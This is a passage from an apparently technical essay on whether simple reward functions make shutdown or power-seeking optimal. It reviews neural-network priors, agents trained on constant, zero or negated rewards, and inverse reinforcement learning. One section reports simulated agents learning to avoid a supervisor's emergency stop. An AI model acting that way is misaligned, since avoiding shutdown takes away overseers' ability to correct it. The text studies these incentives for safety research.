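Before training, a neural network's weights are usually random, so the function it computes is a draw from a prior over functions, though not one defined by program length. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this prior using networks with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, so uniform sampling would practically never produce the same one twice, but their random networks produced some simple functions repeatedly.

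Mingard and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, found an exact result for the smallest case, a single perceptron. A perceptron with n binary inputs multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. If it has no threshold term and its weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the number of input combinations for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

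To prove this, let N be the set of inputs with negative weights. For each combination of switched-on inputs, form a second set from the inputs outside N that are on and the inputs in N that are off. The perceptron's sum is the total size of the weights in this second set minus the total size of the weights in N, so the output is 1 exactly when the second set outweighs N. Each of the 2ⁿ combinations gives a different second set, so the number of 1s is the number of sets that outweigh N. Since the signs are coin flips, N is equally likely to be any of the sets, and so equally likely to have any rank among them.

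Suppose a perceptron with random weights computes a reward of 0 or 1 for each of 128 states, and each of its seven inputs stands for one feature of the state. The zero reward has a probability of 1/128, or 0.8%, compared with about 3 × 10^−39 if all reward functions were equally likely. The probability of rewarding exactly one state is also 1/128. This happens when the weight with the smallest absolute value is positive and the other six are negative, and the rewarded state then has only one feature on. There are seven such states, so each has a probability of 1/896 of being the only one rewarded. If "off" is one of the features and all the others are absent when the agent is off, a reward only for being off is one seventh as likely as the zero reward.

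Random perceptrons thus produce constant rewards far more often than a uniform count implies, but far less often than random BF programs do. A perceptron uses its input unless the weights happen to cancel the input's influence, whereas a BF program has to include an instruction to read its input. Mingard and colleagues proved that adding ReLU layers, in which a unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, strengthens the bias towards functions with very few or very many 1s. They also observed a similar effect from larger threshold terms.

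Even the 0.8% depends on rounding the output to 0 or 1. If the reward is the perceptron's unrounded sum, it is constant only when every weight is exactly zero, which has probability zero. A network with one hidden layer of 40 ReLU units and no threshold terms gives an exactly constant reward only if all 40 units are always off. This requires seven negative weights for each unit, which has probability 2^−280. Without rounding, exact ties would practically never occur, whereas they play a large part in the calculations for program languages. The network could still produce rewards that barely differ between states, and an optimal agent would act on even the smallest differences.

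A later paper by Mingard and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), compares networks with different scales of initial weights. With small weights, the networks favour simple functions strongly enough to offset the much larger number of complex ones. With large weights, they enter a "chaotic regime" and this bias weakens. The scale of the initial weights thus plays a role like that of the reference machine for programs, but an engineer actually chooses the scale, so it can be looked up.

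These priors describe functions before training. Their relevance to goals depends on whether a reward comes from a network and how much of the initial bias remains after training. In the perceptron example, training on a single state with a reward of 1 rules out the zero reward.

### Goals that people invent

In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson and colleagues (2025) collected goals from people instead of generating them at random. They asked participants to make up single-player games, with a way of scoring them, in a simulated room containing objects such as balls and blocks. They translated about a hundred of the games into programs that take a record of play and return a score. Each program is a reward function over histories, so this study is the only one of the group that samples goals directly.

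They also built a model that writes new games by searching for programs that score high on resemblance to human games. The model learned this score by comparing the participants' games with randomly altered copies. Human judges could not tell the model's games from human ones when both came from the same regions of the space of programs. The judges also rated games with higher scores as more fun to play and more human-like.

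The model discourages impossible goals partly by checking whether the conditions in a game occur anywhere in recorded play. A game that requires a ball to be in two places at once would do badly on this check. The check doesn't rule out trivial goals, since anyone can satisfy them. The model can score them lower only to the extent that they differ from the games people wrote, which the score is meant to measure. It therefore estimates which goals are human-like, but not how often a random program in the same language would be trivial.

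The participants' task also limits the evidence. They had to invent a game, and a game that gives the same score however one plays barely counts as one. A shortage of trivial goals in the collection would therefore reflect the task as much as people's preferences, just as the AIQ figures reflect the requirement for a read and a write instruction.

Still, the request resembles a designer's task of specifying a reward. If the program for a game is 100 bits longer than the program for a constant reward, a simplicity prior makes the constant reward about 10³⁰ times as likely as the game, but a person who wants a game would almost never choose it.

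## What trained agents do under constant rewards and rewards for ending

The calculations for the five-state example don't break ties between actions. A trained agent still has to act, and its learning algorithm, its experience and the rule that ends an episode (a single run of the task) can all determine what it does. Researchers have trained agents on constant, zero and reversed rewards, mostly in simulated robots and video games, and the agents usually favor some behaviors over others.

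### Positive rewards and staying alive

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a hand-written reward function. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action in a state came from the expert, and a formula turns D into the agent's reward. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative. Most implementations gave no reward after an episode ended, which is equivalent to an absorbing state with a reward of 0.

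In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much an agent learns from the positive formula alone. They fixed D at 0.5 everywhere, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. The task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. Without seeing any expert recordings, the agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's recorded actions.

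The number follows from Hopper's own reward function, which gives 1 for each step upright, plus an amount for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a hopper that stayed upright without moving forward would score about 1,000. The constant reward seems to have taught the agent to stay upright and little else.

In some video games, an agent can score well mostly by staying alive. According to *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in *Breakout*, because longer games bring more points.

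A positive reward backfires when the task is to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with two states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Suppose the agent goes back to the first state once before finishing. Half of the expert's moves are forward to the second state and half are into the goal, while half of the agent's moves are forward, a quarter are back and a quarter are into the goal. A perfect discriminator then gives a reward of about 0.30 for moving forward, 0 for going back and 0.48 for entering the goal. With γ = 0.99, the detour returns about 1.06 and the expert's route 0.77, so the agent gets a higher return by looping back than by imitating the expert.

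The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With the positive formula and no reward for the absorbing state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. When Kostrikov and colleagues added an input that marks the absorbing state, the discriminator could learn a reward for that state too, and the agent quickly learned both tasks.

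*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that this remedy can fail when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that the remedy requires changes to the environment and turns a task of limited length into an endless one.

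This bias still occurs. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes robots that learn from positive rewards to "stay alive" and never complete the task. It fixes this by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward, so that all of them are negative. Engineers also use the bias on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move from recordings of human motion, adds a constant positive reward at each step to discourage behavior that ends episodes too soon.

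### Negative rewards and ending early

Negative rewards give the agent a reason to end the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues found this in AIRL, an imitation method whose reward is log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Early in training the discriminator easily tells a clumsy agent from the expert, so its output D is low and most rewards are negative. If D is 0.1, for example, the reward is about −2.2 per step. Without discounting, an agent that falls over after 10 steps gets a total of −22, while one that stays up for 100 steps gets −220. Agents commonly learned to finish early to avoid further penalties, although the expert stayed up.

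*DERAIL* (2020) later isolated this effect in a diagnostic test with two versions of a three-state task. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is 1 in one version and −1 in the other. An imitation algorithm that wrongly gives terminal states a value of zero may end both versions early or prolong both, depending on the sign of its learned rewards, and so score very well on one version and fail the other.

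The incentive to end an episode is useful if the only way to end it is to succeed. In *Mountain Car*, a standard test, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) trained agents on it with a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the goal. The penalty is the same everywhere in the valley, but it gives the agent something to learn from on every step. In a version with a wider valley, the agents no longer needed random restarts to help them find the goal. Restarting the car at random moments made little difference, and doing so very often made learning slightly worse.

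An agent that can't gain by ending an episode may avoid penalties by doing nothing useful. *RLVP* (2026) combines a reward for the outcome with penalties for specific missteps that a program can check. In runs that removed the outcome reward and trained on the penalties alone, task success always fell to zero, even though completing the task without missteps would have avoided the penalties just as well.

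Some researchers remove the signal that an episode has ended, because it can reveal what the task is. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), agents were supposed to learn only from people's judgements, so the experimenters removed variable-length episodes and replaced the endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. The curiosity study also removed the end-of-episode signal, and it gave its agents a reward for curiosity but none from the game. They still collected points in many Atari games. Death is an ordinary event for such an agent, which has a reason to avoid it only if it is boring. An agent with zero reward from its task can therefore still seek out new situations, because the learning method adds a bonus for doing so.

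### Zero and reversed rewards with recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, and many performed well.

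The table shows scores for one algorithm, ATAC, on two simulated robots. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert performance. "Medium" recordings come from one moderately good policy, "mixed" recordings from many policies, and "medium and expert" recordings from a moderately good policy and an expert.

| Robot and recordings | Copying the recordings | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
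|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random behaviour | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixed | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The zero reward scores higher than the true reward in the first two rows. Part of this lead arises because, before training on the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the moments when the hopper fell from the recordings. When they also removed the falls for the true reward, its scores rose to 18.8 on the random recordings and 88.1 on the medium ones.

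Part of the explanation is that offline algorithms are pessimistic. They give a low value to any action missing from the recordings, because it could have any consequence. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this with the optimism common in online learning, which encourages an agent to go beyond its existing data. Under a zero reward, a pessimistic algorithm assigns a value of 0 to actions that keep the agent within the recordings and a lower value to those that lead outside them. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the recorded reward, subject to staying within the recorded states and actions, so if that reward is zero, the algorithm learns only to stay within them.

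An agent that stays within the recordings behaves well only if the recordings favour good behaviour. Hopper recordings usually do, because each one ends when the robot falls, so the longest ones tend to show the best hopping. Half-cheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. On half-cheetah, agents trained with the wrong rewards did about as well as agents that copied the recordings when both used the medium recordings, and much worse when the recordings included an expert.

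Suppose the same kind of algorithm learned the five-state example from recordings in which the agent always chose x at S and went to Off. Under a zero reward, it would assign x a value of 0 and y a negative value, so the trained agent would shut down. If the recordings showed only trips to the hub, the agent would go to the hub. The reward is zero in both cases, but the trained agent strictly prefers the action chosen in the recordings.

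On the mixed hopper recordings, another of the algorithms, PSPI, kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps with a zero reward but scored only 32.4, compared with 101.4 with the true reward. The lower score is about a third of an expert's, as in the experiment with the constant positive reward, which suggests that this hopper also stayed up without getting far. When the recordings show several ways of staying up, the incentive to survive doesn't by itself lead the agent to the fast one.

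Results on tasks with a goal differed from the online results. Li and colleagues trained agents on 15 robot-arm tasks in which episodes ended on success and true rewards were between −1 and 0. Negating these rewards makes every step worth at least 0, so an agent that maximizes reward should linger, as the arm did in the imitation experiments. But on a peg-insertion task, ATAC agents trained with the negated reward succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 82% for the true reward and 58% for copying. ATAC is pessimistic, so it assumes the worst about what follows the failed recordings, which stopped after 500 steps, whereas successful recordings ended in an absorbing state where the agent could stay forever. Li and colleagues note that the original version of these tasks, in which success doesn't end the episode, generally has no such bias.

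Two choices in Li and colleagues' experiments helped the agents trained on wrong rewards. First, they removed falls from the recordings. A recorded fall leads to an absorbing state, so an agent could otherwise have stayed within the recordings by falling. Second, they tried up to four combinations of settings for each algorithm and kept the one with the best true score, although they reported results from new runs. The choice of settings therefore used information about the task that the wrong rewards did not contain.

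An agent that fails without the true reward may be failing for another reason. On the medium recordings of a two-legged walker, the algorithm CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards. With the true reward but the falls removed from the recordings, it scored 2.1, so removing the falls explains the failure better than the missing reward does.

Later work on scheduling fits the finding that the reward matters more when recordings are varied. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained offline agents to schedule jobs, penalizing them at each step by the increase in total completion time. The agents learned well from recordings of random schedules, which show many alternatives. The advantage of random schedules shrank or reversed when the reward no longer matched the objective or the recordings were incomplete.

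### Zero reward and an emergency stop

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied a case closer to shutdown, in which agents learned while a simulated supervisor could stop an episode when the agent did something bad. They started from a policy trained to copy demonstrations and used a method that adds a new reward to the one the old policy implicitly maximises. If the new reward is always zero, the old policy should not change.

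In the *Lunar Lander* task, when the algorithm treated a stop as the true end of the episode, the agent learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. The training objective also includes terms other than the new reward, such as staying close to the old policy, which a stopped agent can't collect. Treating the stop as an interruption solved the problem. The algorithm then still counts the estimated value γV(s′) of what would have followed, so being stopped carries no penalty in itself. The effect of a constant reward depends on the same distinction. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this effect a "living cost" when the process can end.

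Pronovost and colleagues also analysed an earlier method that trains an agent only to avoid being stopped by a supervisor. They proved that, in the limit, the method is equivalent to giving the agent zero reward plus a bonus for varied actions, while allowing only policies that the supervisor never stops. When the supervisor objected only to fast descents near the ground, the agents avoided the ground instead of landing, and their behaviour varied considerably between runs.

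Even without any stopping, a zero reward sometimes changed an agent's behavior. On the half-cheetah, the old policy's performance collapsed when the new reward was zero, until the researchers changed how the algorithm represented the old policy. They suspect that the original representation gave too much probability to extreme actions. They also used runs with a zero reward to choose how long to hold the policy fixed at the start of training, since any change in the policy during those runs indicated a fault in the setup.

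The agent in this experiment learned not to trigger the stop. It could not disable the supervisor, and the supervisor was a program, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents would resist being shut down by people. But it shows that a zero reward is compatible with learning to avoid being stopped.

### How far this bears on simple goals

An agent trained on a trivial reward specification therefore need not behave neutrally, which affects how the earlier calculations should treat ties. The optimality probabilities for the zero-first language count each tie in favour of both actions. Training would instead break a tie one way or the other, and predicting which way requires a description of the training as well as the prior.

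Training could also override slight preferences, such as the one-step advantage that a fixed-action reward gives to one choice at S. Pessimism outweighed negated rewards in many of the offline experiments, so it could easily outweigh an advantage that small.

The tendency to survive is also narrower than power-seeking. A hopper that stands on the spot and a lander that hovers both avoid ending the episode, but neither gains options as the agent at the hub does. The offline agents even avoid options that are absent from their recordings.

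The experiments provide very little evidence about how often trivial goals arise. The researchers chose zero, constant and negated rewards because those contain no useful information about the task, so the number of agents trained on them reflects how the studies were designed. The tasks were not a random sample either. Hopper ends when the robot falls because someone decided that falling was failure, and agents trained on a constant reward look competent there largely for that reason. Engineers do write constant rewards, but the one in *HuMBLE* is added to a reward for following commands and another that regularises the robot's behaviour. Estimating how often a constant is the whole reward would require a sample of reward functions that people or training processes actually produced.

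## What observed behaviour can say against degenerate rewards

When nobody can inspect where an agent's reward came from, the agent's behaviour is the main remaining evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has faced the problem of degenerate rewards from the start. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. Under these reward functions, the observed action in each state must be worth at least as much as every alternative, assuming the agent follows the observed policy afterwards.

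Suppose an agent in the five-state example chooses y at S and x at H, and so ends up in A. If γ = 0.9 and R(s) is the reward for being in state s, the condition has two parts:

- At S, 0.9R(H) + 8.1R(A) − 9R(Off) ≥ 0.
- At H, 9R(A) − 9R(B) ≥ 0.

A reward for being in A satisfies both. The zero reward does too, because it makes every term 0, so any policy the agent might have followed would be optimal under it.

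### Why more experiments do not help

Watching the agent in other environments cannot rule out the constant reward of zero. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer change what the actions do and watch the same agent again, as often as the observer likes. Each experiment adds conditions like the two above, which can rule out other rewards, but the zero reward satisfies them all.

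An agent with a constant reward may do anything, including what an agent with another reward would do. An algorithm that always recognised a constant reward would therefore misjudge some agents that do have preferences. Amin and Singh instead redefine success as identifying every non-constant reward up to the choice of zero point and unit, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) count as the same reward. If the true reward is constant, the algorithm may output anything. A small number of well-chosen experiments is enough to meet this standard.

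Experiments do expose the other trivial rewards. If the observer added an action leading back to S in the five-state example, an agent rewarded for being in S would keep returning. Amin and Singh prove that two rewards for states produce the same optimal policies in every environment only if they differ by a shift and a positive rescaling, so only constant rewards are trivial in every environment.

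All of this assumes only that the agent is optimal. To get rid of constants, an observer has to assume more.

### What each remedy assumes

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), researchers have often added constraints or assumptions until the data identify a single reward. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward but not rewards extremely close to it, since dividing a reward by a billion leaves its optimal policies unchanged.

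Ng and Russell instead choose the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the others. They maximise the sum, over all states, of the gap between the value of the observed action and that of the next best action. They also cap the size of the rewards and subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of their absolute values, which favours rewards that are zero in most states.

For the agent that went to A, the total gap is 0.9R(H) + 17.1R(A) − 9R(Off) − 9R(B). With rewards between −1 and 1, a state keeps a non-zero reward only if its coefficient is larger than λ in absolute value:

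| Penalty λ | Reward that the method selects |
|---|---|
| below 0.9 | 1 for H and A, −1 for Off and B |
| 0.9 to 9 | 1 for A, −1 for Off and B |
| 9 to 17.1 | 1 for A |
| above 17.1 | zero |

The preference for simple rewards moves the solution towards the zero reward, and the solution becomes zero again once the preference's weight, λ, is large enough. The user has to keep λ below that threshold, which amounts to ruling out the zero reward in advance.

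Maximum margin assumes that the agent's choices made a large difference to its total reward, which can be false. An agent with a fixed-action reward gains only one step's reward from the better choice at S, but the method favours rewards under which that choice matters more. The method also has no bias against shutdown. If the agent had gone to Off and we counted only the gap at S, the method would select the shutdown reward for λ between 8.1 and 9.

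Another way to force a gap is to compare the expert with a poor policy. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimate the set of rewards under which an expert is close to optimal, and note that this set always contains zero. They then select the reward that gives the expert the largest lead over a poor policy, such as one that acts uniformly at random. They argue that a random policy is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions have the same expected reward. A constant reward gives all actions the same expected reward, so the method rules it out by assumption.

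Kim and colleagues found the same problem in rewards learned from people's comparisons. If one person prefers the first of two recordings and another prefers the second, the reward that best fits both judgements gives the recordings equal scores. Enough disagreement can push the whole reward to zero. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues allow some error or require the preferred recording to score higher by a fixed amount.

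Maximum entropy methods change the model of the agent so that it maximises its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, measured by the entropy of its action probabilities. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this bonus belongs to a broader family of regularisers, terms whose curvature ensures that every reward function has exactly one optimal policy. A constant reward can therefore no longer fit every expert.

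It still fits one kind of behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) gives a formula for every reward consistent with a policy π when the bonus has a weight of 1:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γE[ν(s′)] + ν(s)

ν is any function of the state, and the two terms containing ν form a shaping reward. In the paper's setting, the reward, π and ν may also vary over time. If the agent chooses each of four actions with probability 1/4, the first term is −1.39 for every action and the reward is trivial. If it chooses one of two actions 90% of the time, the first term differs by 2.2 between them and the reward is no longer trivial. An agent that never takes some action doesn't fit the model, because the logarithm of 0 is not finite.

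The shaping terms remain ambiguous, but *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing the agent with the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. This fits the earlier example of a shaping reward that was trivial only at γ = 0.9.

The entropy bonus is an assumption about why agents vary their behaviour, and it can affect how the model treats shutdown. Suppose an agent with zero reward has two actions in every state of the five-state example except Off, where it has no choice and earns no bonus. At γ = 0.9, the model predicts that the agent goes to the hub 512 times as often as to Off, because it keeps earning bonuses after going to the hub. For an observer using this model, a trip to the hub would fit the zero reward almost perfectly.

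Excluding constant rewards doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from several imperfect demonstrators, using an upper limit on how far each one falls short of optimal. They required the rewards to add up to 1, which removes the zero reward but leaves the constant reward that spreads the total evenly. They also needed a baseline policy they could assume was substantially worse than the demonstrators.

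In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, a language model learned to score arithmetic answers that consist of calls to five tools. Each demonstrator knew one tool and made wrong calls for the rest. With their method, the learned score ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. With a maximum entropy method, the figure was 32%, below the 50% of a constant reward, because the method rewarded whatever the demonstrators often did.

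### How many choices outweigh a short program

An observer can give a constant reward a prior probability and update on what the agent does, rather than excluding that reward. This requires predicting how an agent with a constant reward, which is indifferent between its actions, would behave. The simplest prediction is that it chooses among its k actions at random, each with probability 1/k.

Suppose a rival reward predicts each choice with certainty. By Bayes' rule, every correct prediction multiplies the rival's odds against the constant by k, which is worth log₂(k) bits. If the constant's program is b bits shorter, it starts with odds of 2ᵇ to 1 under a simplicity prior and loses its advantage after n choices, where

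n = b / log₂(k)

With four actions, a 20-bit advantage is gone after n = 10 choices, since 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰. Even a 100-bit advantage, like that of a constant over an invented game in the earlier example, lasts only 50 choices. A long and intricate task involves enough choices to cancel any such advantage, which is one argument for setting constants aside when discussing capable agents.

Offsetting 20 bits takes more choices if the rival predicts the agent's behaviour less well. Suppose the rival is the true reward, but the agent follows it only 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three actions at random. Each choice then provides 1.37 bits of evidence on average instead of 2, so offsetting 20 bits takes about 15 choices. If the agent follows its reward only half the time, it takes about 96 choices.

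A rival to the constant reward must also be shorter than a list of the choices it explains. Such a list takes log₂(k) bits for each choice among k actions, which cancels what it gains by predicting them. An observer who sees random behaviour therefore has no reason to abandon the constant reward.

A choice counts as evidence only if the rival reward favours some actions over others. An agent with a reward for A is indifferent between actions once it reaches A, so its behaviour from then on provides no evidence. The five-state example therefore has only two informative choices per run. The table shows how much evidence these choices provide in the zero-first language, assuming that actions count in Off, that agents discount, and that they break ties at random. The agent goes from S to H to A, and the observer then restarts it at S twice and sees the same path each time.

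| Reward | Prior | After y at S | After x at H | After a second run | After a third run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| taking x | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| taking y | 0.125 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| being in S | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| being in Off | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| being in H | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| being in A | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
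| being in B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero reward is more probable after the first run than before it, even though the agent went to the hub. This is because the run ruled out four other rewards, while the zero reward's weight before normalisation fell only by a factor of four. The reward for A becomes more probable than the zero reward only after a second run.

The calculation is weakest in assuming that an indifferent agent breaks ties at random. The offline agents trained on zero rewards kept to the actions in their recordings, and an indifferent agent might always take the first action on a list. If an observer allows for such habits, a constant reward combined with a simple habit can predict regular behaviour perfectly, so seeing more of that behaviour is no longer evidence against the constant reward.

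### One deviation against a fixed-action reward

A fixed-action reward is much easier to rule out. If actions in Off still count towards the reward, an agent that is optimal for the reward for x always takes x, so observing y once rules that reward out. In the table, the agent's first choice rules out the reward for x and its second rules out the reward for y.

This depends on two conditions. The first is that the agent always takes its best action. If it instead does so 97% of the time and takes each of three others 1% of the time, each deviation that a rival reward correctly predicts favours the rival by log₂(97), or about 6.6 bits. A fixed-action reward with a 20-bit advantage would still be slightly ahead after three such deviations but would fall behind at the fourth.

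The other condition is that rewards continue after shutdown. If they stop in Off, choosing y at S can be part of the optimal plan under a reward for x, as calculated earlier. An observer therefore has to check whether taking the rewarded action would have cut off later rewards before counting a deviation as evidence.

### Continued operation against a shutdown reward

An agent with a reward for being in Off, a discount factor below 1 and a switch that always works has no reason to delay switching off, because each step of delay reduces its discounted return. If the agent knows all this and is optimal, one step of continued operation rules out this reward.

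The observer is rarely sure that the agent has a reliable switch within reach and knows it. Suppose the observer is 90% confident of this. A shutdown-seeking agent would then still be running with a probability of at most 10%, so continued operation lowers the odds of a shutdown reward by a factor of about 10, or 3.3 bits. This evidence doesn't build up over time, because an agent without a usable switch on the first day may still lack one on the thousandth. Under these assumptions, no length of operation can cancel a 20-bit advantage for a shutdown reward, whereas ten choices among four actions can cancel one for a constant reward.

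The observer could learn more by offering the agent an off switch and checking that it works. Without a working switch, a shutdown-seeking agent that must pass through the hub, or that expects someone to switch it back on, may gather options first, as earlier calculations showed. An agent that maximises average reward reveals even less, because delaying shutdown doesn't lower its long-run average. It can run for any finite time and still be optimal.

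Shutting down is also weak evidence for a shutdown reward. With the zero-first language, if the agent chooses x at S, the probability of the reward for being in Off rises only from 0.05 to 0.11. The zero reward then has probability 0.56 and the reward for x has 0.28. Nothing the agent does in Off can favour the shutdown reward over the zero reward.

### When the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

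Without restrictions on the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner maps that reward to that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate pairs:

- The indifferent planner ignores its input and always returns π. Its reward is zero.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
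- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

The first pair combines a constant reward with a habit. The second contains a generalised fixed-action reward, in which the rewarded action can differ from state to state.

Proposition 7 of the paper proves that these contrived pairs are among the simplest available, so a simplicity prior does not reject them. The proof starts from the shortest compatible pair. A program can run that planner on that reward to get π, then use π to build a degenerate pair. This takes only a few extra instructions, such as "ignore the input and return this policy" or "give 1 if the action matches this policy". If a language can express these instructions in c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair.

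The proposition applies only to languages in which c is small, since a contrived language can favour any pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

A related result is that negating both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged. A person who wants R and is fairly good at getting it behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and is equally good at failing to get it. The second description adds only two minus signs, so it is nearly the same length as the first.

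More observation can't distinguish between the compatible pairs. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and all the compatible pairs predict the same actions. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore always 1, so observation never changes the odds the prior gives them. Acting on the wrong pair could lead to a large loss. An earlier result on corrupted reward signals shows that for any policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

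Proposition 7 doesn't establish that the degenerate pairs are shorter than the pair people would consider reasonable. To support that claim, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably longer than the shortest one. They argue that the reasonable pair must specify human biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and that it involves many judgements on which cultures and individuals differ. They add that nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving it from behaviour.

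### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo objected that these arguments show only that the reasonable pair is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the reasonable pair should be compared with the shortest program that produces that behaviour. That program may be the reasonable pair itself, in which case the degenerate pairs contain it and are slightly longer.

He also argued that the same reasoning would show that Occam's razor fails in physics, which few people believe. One could describe the history of the universe as "nothing at the start, plus a law that this history happens", which is only slightly longer than the true laws and initial conditions.

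Armstrong replied that physics is a poor comparison. Physicists try to predict events, which corresponds here to predicting the person's actions, and splitting the policy into a planner and a reward is an additional step. The reasonable pair determines which actions are mistakes as well as what the actions are, and he expected this extra information to need extra bits unless the policy's shortest program already supplied it.

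Kokotajlo is right that the argument has a gap. Proposition 7 gives an upper bound on the length of the degenerate pairs, but no theorem gives a lower bound on the length of the reasonable one. If people's brains work by planning towards something like a reward, the reasonable pair could be the shortest.

Kokotajlo's reply still doesn't make inference by simplicity work. If the reasonable pair is the shortest and c is 3 bits, each degenerate pair has at least one eighth of the reasonable pair's weight, and no observation will reduce that ratio. If c is 15 bits, the guaranteed minimum is only about 1 in 33,000. The result therefore depends on a few bits, and their number depends on the reference machine. Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly because the shortest account of human behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward.

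The difficulty is much smaller when the observer knows the planner. Suppose an agent is known to be optimal and has a reward for being in A. A reward of 1 for following the agent's policy explains its behaviour equally well, and even makes that policy the only optimal one. But unless the policy has a short direct description, this second reward function has to include a planning algorithm and a description of the environment to work out the policy, which can make it far longer than the first. When the planner is unknown, the true explanation must also include a planning algorithm, so it loses most of its advantage in length.

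## Reasons for excluding degenerate rewards

The claim that most simple reward functions make it optimal to keep options open is false in the zero-first language unless some of the degenerate rewards are excluded, so excluding them needs a good reason. Watching an agent for long enough can often rule out a constant reward. But a general claim about simple goals has no particular agent to observe, so anyone making it must decide in advance which reward functions belong in the prior.

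### Tests for an ad hoc rule

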